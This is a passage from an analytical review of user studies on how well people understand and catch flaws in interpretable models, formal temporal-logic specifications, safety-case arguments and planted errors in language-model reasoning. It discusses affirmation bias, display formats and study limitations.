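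Participants first predicted the network's output for 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation on screen and sometimes from memory, and learned the correct answer after each one. In 40 more cases, they tried without feedback to reverse the network's output by changing one feature as little as possible. The researchers chose cases so that the explanation agreed with the network 90 per cent of the time. Someone who followed it perfectly would therefore have scored 90 per cent on the predictions, and someone who guessed would have scored about 50.

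| Task | Tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting for mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predicting for wine, from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Reversing the output for wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Hiding the tree reduced accuracy from 78.7 to 63.9 per cent for mushrooms and from 74.8 to 63.9 per cent for wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. The tree probably did better for mushrooms partly because the mushroom data were less linear. The mushroom tree also had two fewer leaves than the wine tree.

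In a preliminary study, 24 students thought aloud while using both forms, and their comments suggest why memory mattered. With the tree, they compared a feature with its threshold, followed the branch and repeated the process. This is quick when the tree is in view, but without it they had to remember each feature, its threshold and what came next. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72.

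With the weights, some students multiplied each value by its weight and estimated the total. Others instead looked for unusually high or low values and remembered only whether each feature counted for or against an outcome, which takes much less memory.

Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of these strategies and fitted it to each participant's answers in the main study. For wine, simulated readers who relied on rough impressions of the weights were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those who did the arithmetic, probably because the numbers were large. For mushrooms, the arithmetic was easier, and simulated readers who did it were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for those who relied on rough impressions. The size of the numbers in a score can therefore affect how easy it is to use, even if its logical form stays the same.

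The advantage of weights when participants worked from memory is less certain than it looks from the figures. The tutorial on weights advised participants to concentrate on features that usually made large contributions, while the tutorial on trees offered no comparable shortcut. Every participant also saw some kind of explanation and received feedback, so the weights group may have learned partly from the correct answers rather than from the weights.

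### When the explanation changes but the AI doesn't

The low score for reversing the output for wine seems to come partly from the tree's imperfect match to the network. To change a tree's output, many people moved a feature near the top or bottom of the tree just past its threshold. In the computer model's simulations for wine, this reversed the tree's output 61 per cent of the time but the network's only 33 per cent. For simulated readers of the weights, the two main strategies reversed the output calculated from the weights 56 or 57 per cent of the time and the network's output 47 to 50 per cent.

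If the tree had been the real model, people who read it might have done at least as well as those who read the weights. The researchers had checked that the explanation and the network usually agreed on the original cases, but the two may disagree after someone changes a feature. People who made the smallest possible change also ended up close to the tree's threshold, where a slight difference between the tree and the network matters most. This account relies on simulated readers, and the simulation matched people's accuracy less closely on this task than on prediction.

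Some people also acted out of habit, repeating a change they had made in an earlier case whether or not it suited the new one. The computer model attributed about 43 per cent of the tree group's attempts to this shortcut, which had the lowest success rate of all the strategies.

Low fidelity could also mislead an overseer who tests an AI by changing one feature of a case, because the change may have the right effect on the tree but not on the AI.

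These results also come from a selected group. A comprehension test screened out another 300 people, almost half of the 640 who took part. The test covered how to read the explanations, so if one form was harder to learn, the test may have removed many of the people who would have shown the difference.

The experiment measured only comprehension. The researchers replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" to stop participants from using what they already knew, so they could not have noticed that the AI was calling a dangerous mushroom edible.

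### Missing a mistake with the weights in view

The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came closer to testing whether people catch flaws, because the additive model made large mistakes that people could recognise from general knowledge. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so a third bathroom added as much to a one-bedroom apartment as to a four-bedroom one. This is another missing interaction, since the value of a bathroom should depend on the number of bedrooms.

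In the first experiment, the two unusual apartments came after ten ordinary ones. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. For each apartment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The model priced the invented apartment far too high, so an estimate further from the model's meant a better correction.

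The table shows how seeing the weights affected people's corrections for the invented apartment.

| Experiment | People | Procedure | Effect of seeing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Smaller corrections (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before seeing the model | No significant effect (p = 0.85) |
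| 4, without a warning | 397 | No guess about the model's prediction | Smaller corrections (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | The same, plus a note about the unusual layout | No significant effect (p = 0.996) |

Seeing the weights did not significantly affect corrections for the real apartment with two bathrooms in any of the three experiments that included it. In the first two, however, people who saw the weights gave estimates further from the apartment's sale price. People without a model did better on this apartment than people with one, although the model helped with ordinary apartments.

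Besides information overload, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. People who saw the two-feature model's weights could predict its output well, so when it overpriced an apartment, the price they had guessed it would give was already too high. Those who saw no weights tended to guess lower because they wrongly assumed the model would account for the layout.

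The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and people who saw the weights still made smaller corrections, so anchoring on their own guesses can't fully explain the difference.

But overload may not be the right explanation. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, which has few numbers to read. The researchers also noted that the number of features did not strongly affect error detection in their earlier experiments, though overload should have made detection worse with eight weights than with two. People may have spent time on the weights instead of looking at the apartment. A warning would help whether or not overload was the cause.

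The weights did help the researchers, who could see that the model overvalued extra bathrooms and used this flaw to design the invented apartment. The researchers were searching the model for a weakness, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another. An organisation might therefore get more from visible weights by having someone inspect the model before anyone uses it on individual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them, but they did not test this.

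The researchers caution that trees or rule lists might give different results. A tree that split on bedrooms before bathrooms could have avoided this mistake. If it had made the mistake, there is no evidence on whether people would have noticed it sooner.

### Reading curves and interactions

A generalised additive model gives each feature a curve instead of a single weight, and a reader can inspect each curve separately. Doctors have found dangerous patterns in medical models this way, but the user studies published in 2025 and 2026 mostly asked people to describe or use the curves rather than to look for faults.

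Interactions are awkward to show in additive models. In bicycle hire data, for example, rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes on working days and around midday on days off. A plain additive model averages the two patterns into one curve for the hour of the day. The usual remedy is to add a heatmap for each important pair of features, but this spreads the effect of the hour over a curve and several heatmaps.

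*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes giving one feature several curves and choosing between them with a simple condition. For example, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m., the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. The model is still a sum, but the choice of curve works like the lender's rule, "if a then b, else c".

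Twenty-five people, ranging from novices to experts in machine learning, used both formats to answer questions about how the predicted number of rentals changed with the hour. They got 54 per cent right with the separate curves and 34 per cent with the heatmaps. Among the 13 who called themselves advanced or expert, the figures were 65 and 31 per cent, so experience with heatmaps didn't remove the difference. The researchers did not balance the order in which people used the two formats, so practice may account for some of the gap. Even with the separate curves, people got almost half of the answers wrong, although the questions only required them to read the model correctly.

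Preferences are a poor substitute for such tests. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) prepared 92 additive models of bicycle hire with about equal accuracy. The models differed in which features they included, how detailed their curves were and how many interactions they had. The 108 participants, who all had management experience, each rated several models for helpfulness and then used one final model to write five insights for a bicycle-hire company. A program chose the final model to suit the participant's ratings in 53 cases and at random in the other 55.

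The program selected 44 different models for the 53 people, so tastes varied. Yet people with a model that suited them produced no better insights, averaging 1.82 points out of 6 compared with 1.88 in the other group. Rosenberger and colleagues note that most insights simply described the plots, for instance that rentals were highest on certain days. Someone can describe a curve accurately without considering whether it makes sense. An earlier study, *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), asked people to rank and rate such plots by mental effort, but those judgments also don't show whether people would notice an implausible plot.

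### Equations, points and directional rules in finance

A lender can also present one additive model in several ways. In August 2026, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, in *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), started with equations that predict loan default and online fraud and rewrote them in simpler forms. Each equation multiplies the features together after raising each to a power, which amounts to adding up weighted logarithms. For loans, the researchers first cut the equation from 42 features to seven. The fraud model kept four:

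| Form | The fraud model |
|---|---|
| Equation | Multiply together the IP shared count to the power 0.56, the device shared count to the power 0.27, the sex indicator to the power 0.01 and the purchase value to the power −0.01. |
| Directional rule | Predict fraud when the IP shared count is high, the device shared count is high, the sex indicator is 1 and the purchase value is low. |
| Scorecard | Give 5 points for a high IP shared count, 2 for a high device shared count, 1 if the sex indicator is 1 and 1 for a low purchase value. Flag totals of at least 8. |
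| Tally | Flag the transaction if all four conditions hold. |

Thirty-six people compared the four forms for both models. When asked how a given condition affected the prediction, they answered correctly 92 to 100 per cent of the time for every form. They also rated all three simpler forms as easier to understand than the equation.

Participants' preferences for practical use differed by profession. People with a background in finance or risk chose the directional rule 57 per cent of the time, the scorecard or tally 29 per cent and the equation 14 per cent. AI researchers chose the scorecard or tally 72 per cent of the time, the directional rule 18 per cent and the equation 10 per cent. The groups had only 14 and 20 members, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the contrast is large enough to take seriously. A developer who picks the form that colleagues like best may pick one that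 the eventual overseers would not choose.

Participants did not see how well each form worked, which varied considerably. On a measure of how well a model picks out the people who default, where guessing would score about 0.10, the shortened loan equation scored 0.885, the directional rule 0.642, the scorecard 0.329 and the tally 0.300. The scorecard and tally scored so much lower because they reduced each number to "high" or "low", usually split at the median. Lumadjeng and colleagues did not look for the best dividing lines, so a carefully designed scorecard would probably do better.

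The directional rule is also easy to misread. The program behind it adds the logarithms of the features, each with a plus or minus sign, so a very high value for one feature can make up for a low value of another. But the rule looks like an "and" rule, in which every condition must hold. The comprehension questions covered only the direction of each feature's effect, so someone who took the "and" literally could still have answered them correctly.

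The fraud model uses the customer's sex, which an overseer might well object to. The importance of this feature varies greatly between forms. In the equation, changing the sex indicator alters the score by only about 7 per cent, while the IP shared count can alter it almost 50-fold. The directional rule gives both features the same strength. In the scorecard, the sex indicator is worth 1 point out of 9, and a customer can reach the threshold without it. The tally requires all four conditions, so it can never flag a customer whose sex indicator is 0.

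The researchers asked about comprehension, ease and preference, but not whether the model should use sex at all. Asking that would have made the survey a small test of flaw detection. It would not have isolated the effect of form, because the four versions treat sex so differently that they amount to different policies. A company that chose the tally because it was easy to read would have made sex decisive, although it is a nearly irrelevant feature.

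## People checking formal specifications for safety

A rule or scorecard gives a decision for one case at a time, but a robot acts over many steps. Its designers therefore also need requirements for whole sequences of actions, such as reaching a destination without ever coming close to another vehicle. They often write these requirements as formal specifications, which are logical formulas that the robot's behaviour must satisfy. A few experiments have asked people to judge whether a specification is safe. These are some of the only direct tests of whether people catch flaws.

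### "Always" and "eventually"

Temporal logic adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". "Always from a to b" means a condition holds at every step in that period, and "eventually from a to b" means it holds at least once. Logicians write these operators as G ("globally") and F ("finally").

Suppose a robot starts in the bottom left corner of a grid and has 30 steps to reach a goal in column 5 of the bottom row. A guard stands still in column 3 of the third row up and catches anything that comes within one square. The robot may follow any plan that meets this specification:

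eventually from 0 to 30 (column = 5 and row = 1), and always from 0 to 30 (row ≤ 2)

The specification requires the robot to reach the goal at some point and to stay in the bottom two rows the whole time. A reader can easily find a safe plan, going straight along row 1, but the specification also lets the robot walk along row 2, where the guard would catch it. Changing "row ≤ 2" to "row ≤ 1" would make the specification safe.

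Applying a specification means taking one plan and checking whether it meets the requirements. An overseer has to judge the specification itself, which is acceptable only if this holds:

for every plan, if the plan meets the specification, then the robot avoids the guard and reaches the goal

An overseer can reject the specification after finding one bad plan, but must be sure there are none before approving it. The formula also doesn't mention the guard, so the overseer has to supply that requirement.

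### Claims of interpretability

Researchers who use programs to learn temporal logic formulas from data often call those formulas interpretable. Siu, Leahy and Mann quote one in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023). It means that if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then v must stay at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490, and otherwise y must fall below 10.54 at least once between 473 and 491. This rule has the same "if a then b, else c" structure as the lender's rule. A patient reader can understand it but still not know whether the behaviour it describes is safe.

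The three researchers searched one database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic and words such as "interpretable". They found 38, of which 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited relevant social science, but none used it in their methods, and none of the 25 tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors. A single search is a limited sample, but these results suggest that the field was relying on intuition.

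### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu, Leahy and Mann then ran a test with 62 adults. Most came from the general public, and 13 were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. The blue team in a grid-based game of capture the flag had to reach a flag, bring it home and avoid any red players, who never moved. Participants saw a starting position and a specification, and chose one of three answers:

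- The specification is valid, because every plan that meets it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can meet it.
- It is invalid, because a plan can meet it and still lose.

Each person judged 30 of the 60 cases after a tutorial and practice questions with feedback. The researchers paid extra for each correct answer and gave a bonus for the highest score.

The specifications came in three formats: the raw formula in symbols, an English translation with each condition on its own line and nested parts indented, and a decision tree with the conditions as its questions.

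On average, people got 13.6 of the 30 judgements right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored 50 per cent on average.

Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (its correlation with the score was 0.28). Education was also a significant factor in the main analysis, though not in a follow-up correlation. The format of the specification, its complexity and the participant's age had no significant effect.

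Confidence barely indicated whether an answer was right. People were more confident in their correct answers by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Those familiar with formal methods were very confident throughout, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Booth's participants, who only had to apply formulas, had been noticeably less confident when they were wrong. An overseer's doubts may therefore be a better sign that they have misread a rule than that the rule is unsafe.

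Participants tended to prefer the English version when they rated the formats afterwards, although the differences were small. Opinions varied most about the tree, which some people found the easiest format and others the hardest.

### Affirmation bias

People gave significantly more right answers than wrong ones when a specification was valid, but significantly more wrong answers than right ones when it allowed the blue team to lose. Both effects were large. Siu, Leahy and Mann call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to accept a specification as valid whether or not it is. This is especially bad in a safety check because the specifications that people wrongly accept are the dangerous ones.

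People may be generally reluctant to say no. They take longer to process negative information than positive, and may settle for the answer that takes less effort. But the researchers also suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the example with the guard, such a person would notice the safe route along row 1 and approve the specification without considering row 2. Reluctant overseers need encouragement to object, but those who stop searching too early need to see a losing plan.

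The scoring may also have understated how well people detected flawed specifications. Someone who realised that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit, so the test combined detecting a flaw with a simple kind of error localisation. When a specification was valid, people did not have to choose a reason.

### What the missing format effect can exclude

The experiment is the most direct test so far of whether form affects flaw detection, and it detected no difference between the three formats. The 62 people made 1,860 judgements, or about 620 per format if the formats were equally common. If the judgements are treated as independent, the experiment had roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 8-percentage-point difference between two formats, and less than an even chance of detecting a 5-point difference. The result is therefore evidence against a large advantage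 for any of the formats, but not against a modest one.

The main analysis also tested only whether format affected overall correctness. A format that made people more suspicious could have helped them catch more flawed specifications without changing their total score.

Of the three formats, only the tree rearranged the logic, so only the comparison with the tree bears on logical form. The English version kept the formula's structure and replaced its symbols with words, so the comparison between those two is about notation and layout.

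The evidence that complexity has no effect is weaker still. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting, which is simple compared with specifications for real robots. There was a slight trend towards more errors on the more complex ones, and Siu, Leahy and Mann think stronger factors may have masked the effect. When people score no better than they would by always answering "valid", an experiment is unlikely to detect any benefit from a simpler formula or a better layout.

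### Making people show their work

If people approve specifications because they stop searching too early, making them search longer should help. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja, Siu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 adults. Each participant judged whether each of ten specifications guaranteed a win for a blue agent, which had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player.

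The control group only had to answer. The other two groups first had to draw routes on the grid that met the specification: three winning routes before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". The losing route amounts to a proof of invalidity. In one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the specification, while the other group got no feedback.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
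|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

People who drew routes spent about twice as long on the task, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. After the researchers excluded eight people who had given up, each group had only about 14 members. With groups this small and scores that varied by about 15 points from person to person, the experiment could reliably detect only an improvement of roughly 16 points or more. It shows that drawing routes does not greatly improve accuracy, though it may help a little.

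Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in the earlier experiment. Much of that gap may come from having two possible answers instead of three. Someone who knew 30 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest at random would average 65 per cent with two options and 53 per cent with three.

In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the routes people drew broke the specification, sometimes by a single step and sometimes because the person had ignored part of it. People who drew correct routes were more likely to answer correctly when the specification was valid, but more likely to answer wrongly when it was invalid. They could understand the formula well enough to find three winning routes that met it, then approve it without finding the losing route that also met it.

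Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the affirmation bias did not clearly reappear. This could be because there were fewer participants or the task was different. Requiring three routes for a "valid" answer and only one for "invalid" may also have made approval less tempting, although that doesn't apply to the control group.

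One participant had the promising strategy of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted the red players to catch it. If it couldn't get caught, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. This strategy replaces a vague search for problems with a search for the worst plan the specification allows. The researchers suggest training people to look for such cases, and wonder whether lawyers or forensic accountants might be better at it than experts in logic.

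### Misreading the formula

Some overseers will misunderstand the formula before they even begin to search. Two of the researchers behind *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although some of the audience knew the logic. It is simpler than the related logic in the capture-the-flag experiment, with yes-or-no conditions and no measured quantities.

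The researchers then studied how often people misunderstand such formulas. After a preliminary round to find good questions, they tested two groups of students who had taken lectures on the logic and one group of researchers who had used it before.

| Group | Errors when putting formulas into English | Errors when writing formulas from English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
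| 11 students who thought aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common reading error among the researchers involved "always", and people more often imagined a missing "always" than overlooked one that was there. This could be dangerous in a safety check. The formula "if the left lane is occupied, do not merge" has no time operator, so it applies only to the first moment. It needs "always" in front to cover the rest of the journey. An overseer who imagines the missing word would approve a specification that lets the car merge into an occupied lane one step later.

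The students had more trouble with "until". In this logic, "x until y" guarantees that y will eventually happen. Half of the larger group of students and nine of the 11 others thought that x could continue forever without y. They would see nothing wrong with "stay in this lane until the left lane is clear", even though no car could satisfy it if the left lane never cleared.

Operator names also mattered. Students misunderstood an operator called "after", which refers to the next moment, and they seemed to do better when the researchers renamed it "next_state" without changing the logic.

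Greenman and colleagues also tested comprehension by asking people whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann reanalysed those answers to look for an affirmation bias. People gave more right answers than wrong ones, except in one of the three groups, where the difference was not significant for sequences that did not satisfy the formula. This fits the idea that people find it harder to say no, but one non-significant result is weak evidence for it.

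Older studies of Z, a language for specifying software, had similar results. In the 1990s, Vinter and co-workers found that computer scientists trained in Z often relied on the shortcuts of everyday language. For example, they treated a case as relevant to a rule because the two used the same words, even if the rule didn't apply. Their accuracy depended more on years of experience than on type of training. Short courses helped them read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

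Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) were more optimistic about Z. Students taking a course on specification did best at recognising its symbols, the task least like oversight, which they got right 89 per cent of the time. They scored 79 per cent on logical implications and 63 per cent on incomplete operations.

Translating specifications into English does not remove the problem. Vinter's team found that English versions encouraged people to use everyday shortcuts instead of logic. Hurley and colleagues therefore wrote operators such as "always" as words but did not translate their specifications into ordinary sentences.

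### Specifications written by machines

Language models now write many formal specifications, so people increasingly have to check formulas that no person has thought through. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) includes an example for a program that should return the first of the longest strings in a list. The specification compiles, but it requires that no position where the answer appears come after any position that holds a longest string. If the list is "a", "a", the answer appears in the second position and the first position also holds a longest string, so a correct program fails. In the capture-the-flag experiment, the right answer for a specification like this would have been that no plan can meet it.

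Evaluations with people don't always test whether they notice such errors. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated how well machine-written specifications captured what a program was meant to do. They rated the output of two systems about the same as the reference specifications. That is encouraging if the students could recognise a bad specification, but the ratings alone don't show that they could.

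There is better evidence that people can learn to use simple temporal logic. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic did well at writing and interpreting formal queries about a driving agent's behaviour. Some mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", and others from constraints on the agent's path, which some participants didn't understand and mostly ignored. The task tested comprehension, but ignoring a constraint would be a serious mistake in a safety check.

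Several recent proposals try to make checking easier. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the language model explain which part of the formula matches which part of the original requirement, and discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) aims to let people correct a specification without reading formal notation.

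Another approach shows people examples instead of a formula. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a program looks for behaviour that one candidate formula allows and another forbids, then asks the user whether that behaviour is acceptable. In one example, the program's current formula requires a robot to deliver at some point after every pickup. The program shows the user a robot that picks up twice before delivering. The formula allows this, but the user rejects it, which shows that the formula is too permissive.

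This turns a question about every possible plan into a question about one plan, which people should find much easier. Siu, Leahy and Mann had similarly recommended showing example behaviour alongside a specification or asking people to choose between several specifications. But the method depends on the user knowing what behaviour is acceptable and on the program picking revealing examples.

Hurley and colleagues suggest one way to choose which plans to show the overseer. Signal temporal logic, which both capture-the-flag experiments used, can measure the margin by which a plan meets a specification. In the guard example, a plan that enters row 2 only just satisfies "row ≤ 2", while one that stays in row 1 has a row to spare. A program that displayed the plans with the smallest margins would therefore tend to show the overseer the dangerous ones. This wouldn't work for every flaw, since a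 plan can meet a badly written specification by a wide margin and still be unsafe.

### Fallacies in safety arguments

People who oversee large systems often review a safety case as well as a specification. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Some engineers write it as text, and others draw it as a diagram using a notation such as Goal Structuring Notation, which links each claim to the claims and evidence that support it.

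In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006), two of the researchers independently searched three real safety cases for bad reasoning. The counts below exclude one objection they later withdrew.

| Safety case | Format reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft | Diagram | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
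| Storing nuclear waste in clay | Bulleted text | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all of Europe's air traffic | Diagram | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The two reviewers agreed on only 8 of the 45 fallacies. They disagreed partly because reviewer A stopped flagging one type of bad inference after its first few appearances. Excluding that type, they agreed on 4 of 29. Such a small overlap suggests that a third reviewer would have found more.

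Some of the fallacies were hard to see because each statement looked reasonable. The conclusion of one argument was that the design of a flight crew training programme was valid, but three of its four supporting statements were only that parts of the programme had a specification. The conclusion of another was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe, but the argument didn't cover what happens when an aircraft crosses from one region to another.

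The text had far fewer fallacies than the diagrams, but this is weak evidence about the effect of format because the cases had different authors and subjects, and both reviewers thought the one about nuclear waste made the most convincing argument.

Some researchers have proposed writing safety arguments in formal logic so that software can check them. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon (2015) examined 20 papers proposing this and found that none had substantial evidence of a benefit. He points out that a proof checker can catch only errors in an argument's form. Suppose someone argues that banks are next to rivers, that the Desert Bank is a bank, and that the Desert Bank is therefore next to a river. The software would accept this argument, but a person would see at once that "bank" has two meanings. None of the types of fallacy that Greenwell and colleagues found in the three safety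 cases was strictly an error of form.

Graydon also says that nobody knows how often human reviewers miss errors of form. He suggests an experiment in which one group of reviewers looks for both kinds of fallacy and another looks only for the kind that software can't detect. Researchers would compare how long the two groups take and count the errors of form that the first group misses. He suggests also testing whether managers and engineers understand a formal argument as well as an ordinary one, since formal notation could prevent some of them from reviewing it.

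Newer work still leaves much of the checking to people. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls language-model tools that look for weaknesses in safety cases promising, but notes that they cover a limited range of problems and rely on human judgement. Reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers do. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) adds that when the argument is hard to extract from the documents, reviewers may review its presentation instead of its content.

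In *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues (2004) tested whether structuring an argument helps people see its weaknesses. They gave 22 employees of a research company an article of up to 2,000 words that seemed reasonable but had significant holes. One article argued that better health care in the United States could also be cheaper, and the other that the Saudi monarchy would fall within ten years. Neither dealt with obvious objections. Participants rated how sound the argument was, sorted it into a template with boxes for parts such as the claim, the evidence, the reasoning that connects them and possible rebuttals, and then rated it again.

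After filling in the template, people rated the health care article 0.6 points lower on a five-point scale. This result is fragile, because it was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. Ratings of the Saudi article did not change significantly, although the researchers had written it to fit the template. People found the template no easier than average to fill in, and their answers varied widely. For the Saudi article, one person listed a single piece of evidence and another listed 22.

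The experiment had no control group, so a second reading alone might have lowered the rating. And because both articles were flawed, the ratings can't show whether the template helped people notice the flaws or just made them more critical.

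## People finding planted errors in language-model reasoning

An experimenter can check whether readers have found an argument's actual flaw by planting one error in a sound argument and asking them to point to it. Researchers have recently done this with chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before their answers. These experiments directly measure whether people detect flaws, and some also measure whether people can locate them. They compare different layouts of reasoning about the same question, so they test logical form in a looser sense than the experiments on equivalent formulas did.

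### One wrong step in four formats

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, illustrate their formats with a problem about a bathroom floor. The floor is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, each tile is 6 inches across, and the question asks for the area in square feet. The right answer is 50. Here is a solution in plain text, with an invented mistake:

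The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches, and the length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches. The width is therefore 60 ÷ 10 = 6 feet, and the length is 120 ÷ 12 = 10 feet. The area is 6 × 10 = 60 square feet.

A foot has 12 inches, so the third calculation should have divided by 12. The same solution can also appear as separate steps, as pseudo-code (a program-like notation for people to read), or as a graph with arrows connecting each value to the values that produced it.

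| Step | Stepwise text | Pseudo-code | Part of the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The width is 10 tiles of 6 inches, or 60 inches. | `inches_wide = 10 × 6` | 10 and 6 → multiply → 60 |
| 2 | The length is 20 tiles of 6 inches, or 120 inches. | `inches_long = 20 × 6` | 20 and 6 → multiply → 120 |
| 3 | The width is 60 ÷ 10 = 6 feet. | `feet_wide = inches_wide ÷ 10` | 60 → divide by 10 → 6 |
| 4 | The length is 120 ÷ 12 = 10 feet. | `feet_long = inches_long ÷ 12` | 120 → divide by 12 → 10 |
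| 5 | The area is 6 × 10 = 60 square feet. | `area = feet_wide × feet_long` | 6 and 10 → multiply → 60 |

The graph has one branch for the width and another for the length, and they meet at the last multiplication. A reader who compares the branches will see "divide by 10" in one and "divide by 12" in the other. The pseudo-code puts the same two operations on neighbouring lines. But if the solution had divided both measurements by 10, the branches would match, and only someone who remembered how many inches are in a foot would notice the error.

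### The experiment with 125 students

Zhou's team used school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection, with solutions of four to seven steps. Other researchers had already planted and labelled nine kinds of error in such solutions, including wrong calculations, numbers misread from the problem, invented facts, missing steps and steps that contradicted earlier ones. Language models marked the facts, steps and calculations in each solution, then put the same content into templates for the four formats.

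The 125 participants were students at two American universities, and each saw only one format. They judged ten solutions. One was correct, and the other nine each contained a different kind of error. Participants who called a solution incorrect also had to type in the step where it went wrong. They had no time limit.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
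|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

People shown any of the three new formats were significantly better than people shown plain text, both at judging solutions and at identifying the wrong step. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three new formats, and no two formats differed significantly in how long people took.

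The paper reports the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for accuracy, localisation and time in its overall tests of whether the four formats differ. Three different measures would hardly ever produce identical statistics, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The result for time is the most doubtful, because the average times differ by less than 7 seconds while individual times varied by around 40 seconds. The main findings don't depend on these overall tests, because the comparisons between pairs of formats have separate statistics.

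### When nearly every solution is wrong

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a participant who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90 per cent, which is better than the average in any group. Accuracy in this test therefore rewards suspicion. It combines hits and false alarms in very unequal proportions:

accuracy = 0.9 × hit rate + 0.1 × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The plain-text group caught between 70.6 per cent of the wrong solutions, if nobody in the group flagged the correct one, and 81.7 per cent, if everybody did. The same calculation gives a range of 84.0 to 95.1 per cent for the graph group. The graph group must have caught more of the wrong solutions, because its lowest possible rate is higher than the plain-text group's highest. But the graph may only have made people more suspicious.

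Each person saw only one correct solution, which is too few to settle the matter. That gives about 31 judgements for each format, and if six of those were false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 36 per cent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, but say that a balanced test with all nine kinds of error would have needed 18 questions and tired people out. They could have kept to ten questions by giving each person five correct solutions and a random five of the nine errors.

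Localisation is the stronger measure because people can't score well just by flagging every solution. Someone who did that and picked steps at random would find the right step only 14 to 25 per cent of the time, depending on the number of steps. University students can also reject a wrong solution to a school problem without reading its reasoning, by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers, but they have to look at the reasoning to locate the error.

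The graph beat plain text by 19 percentage points on localisation and 12 on accuracy, so the gap was larger on the measure that is harder to inflate. This is good evidence that something about the new displays helped people find errors. A small part of the localisation gap could have arisen because the plain text came as a series of paragraphs, which may have made it harder for some readers who had spotted the mistake to say which step it was in.

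### What the new displays added

The three new formats differed from the plain text in much more than structure. All three kept the problem and a summary of its key numbers in a panel on the left, gave each variable its own colour across the problem, summary and solution, and had buttons for moving through the steps. The stepwise text and the graph also showed one step at a time.

The stepwise text had the same aids as the graph but kept the reasoning as text, which helps separate the effect of the aids from that of the graph. Accuracy rose by 7 points with the stepwise text and 12 with the graph, and localisation rose by 13 and 19, so most of the improvement appeared without a graph. The remaining 5 points in accuracy and 6 in localisation could come from the arrows and branches or from chance. To find out, researchers would need to compare a static graph with static numbered steps, both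 without colours, summaries or buttons.

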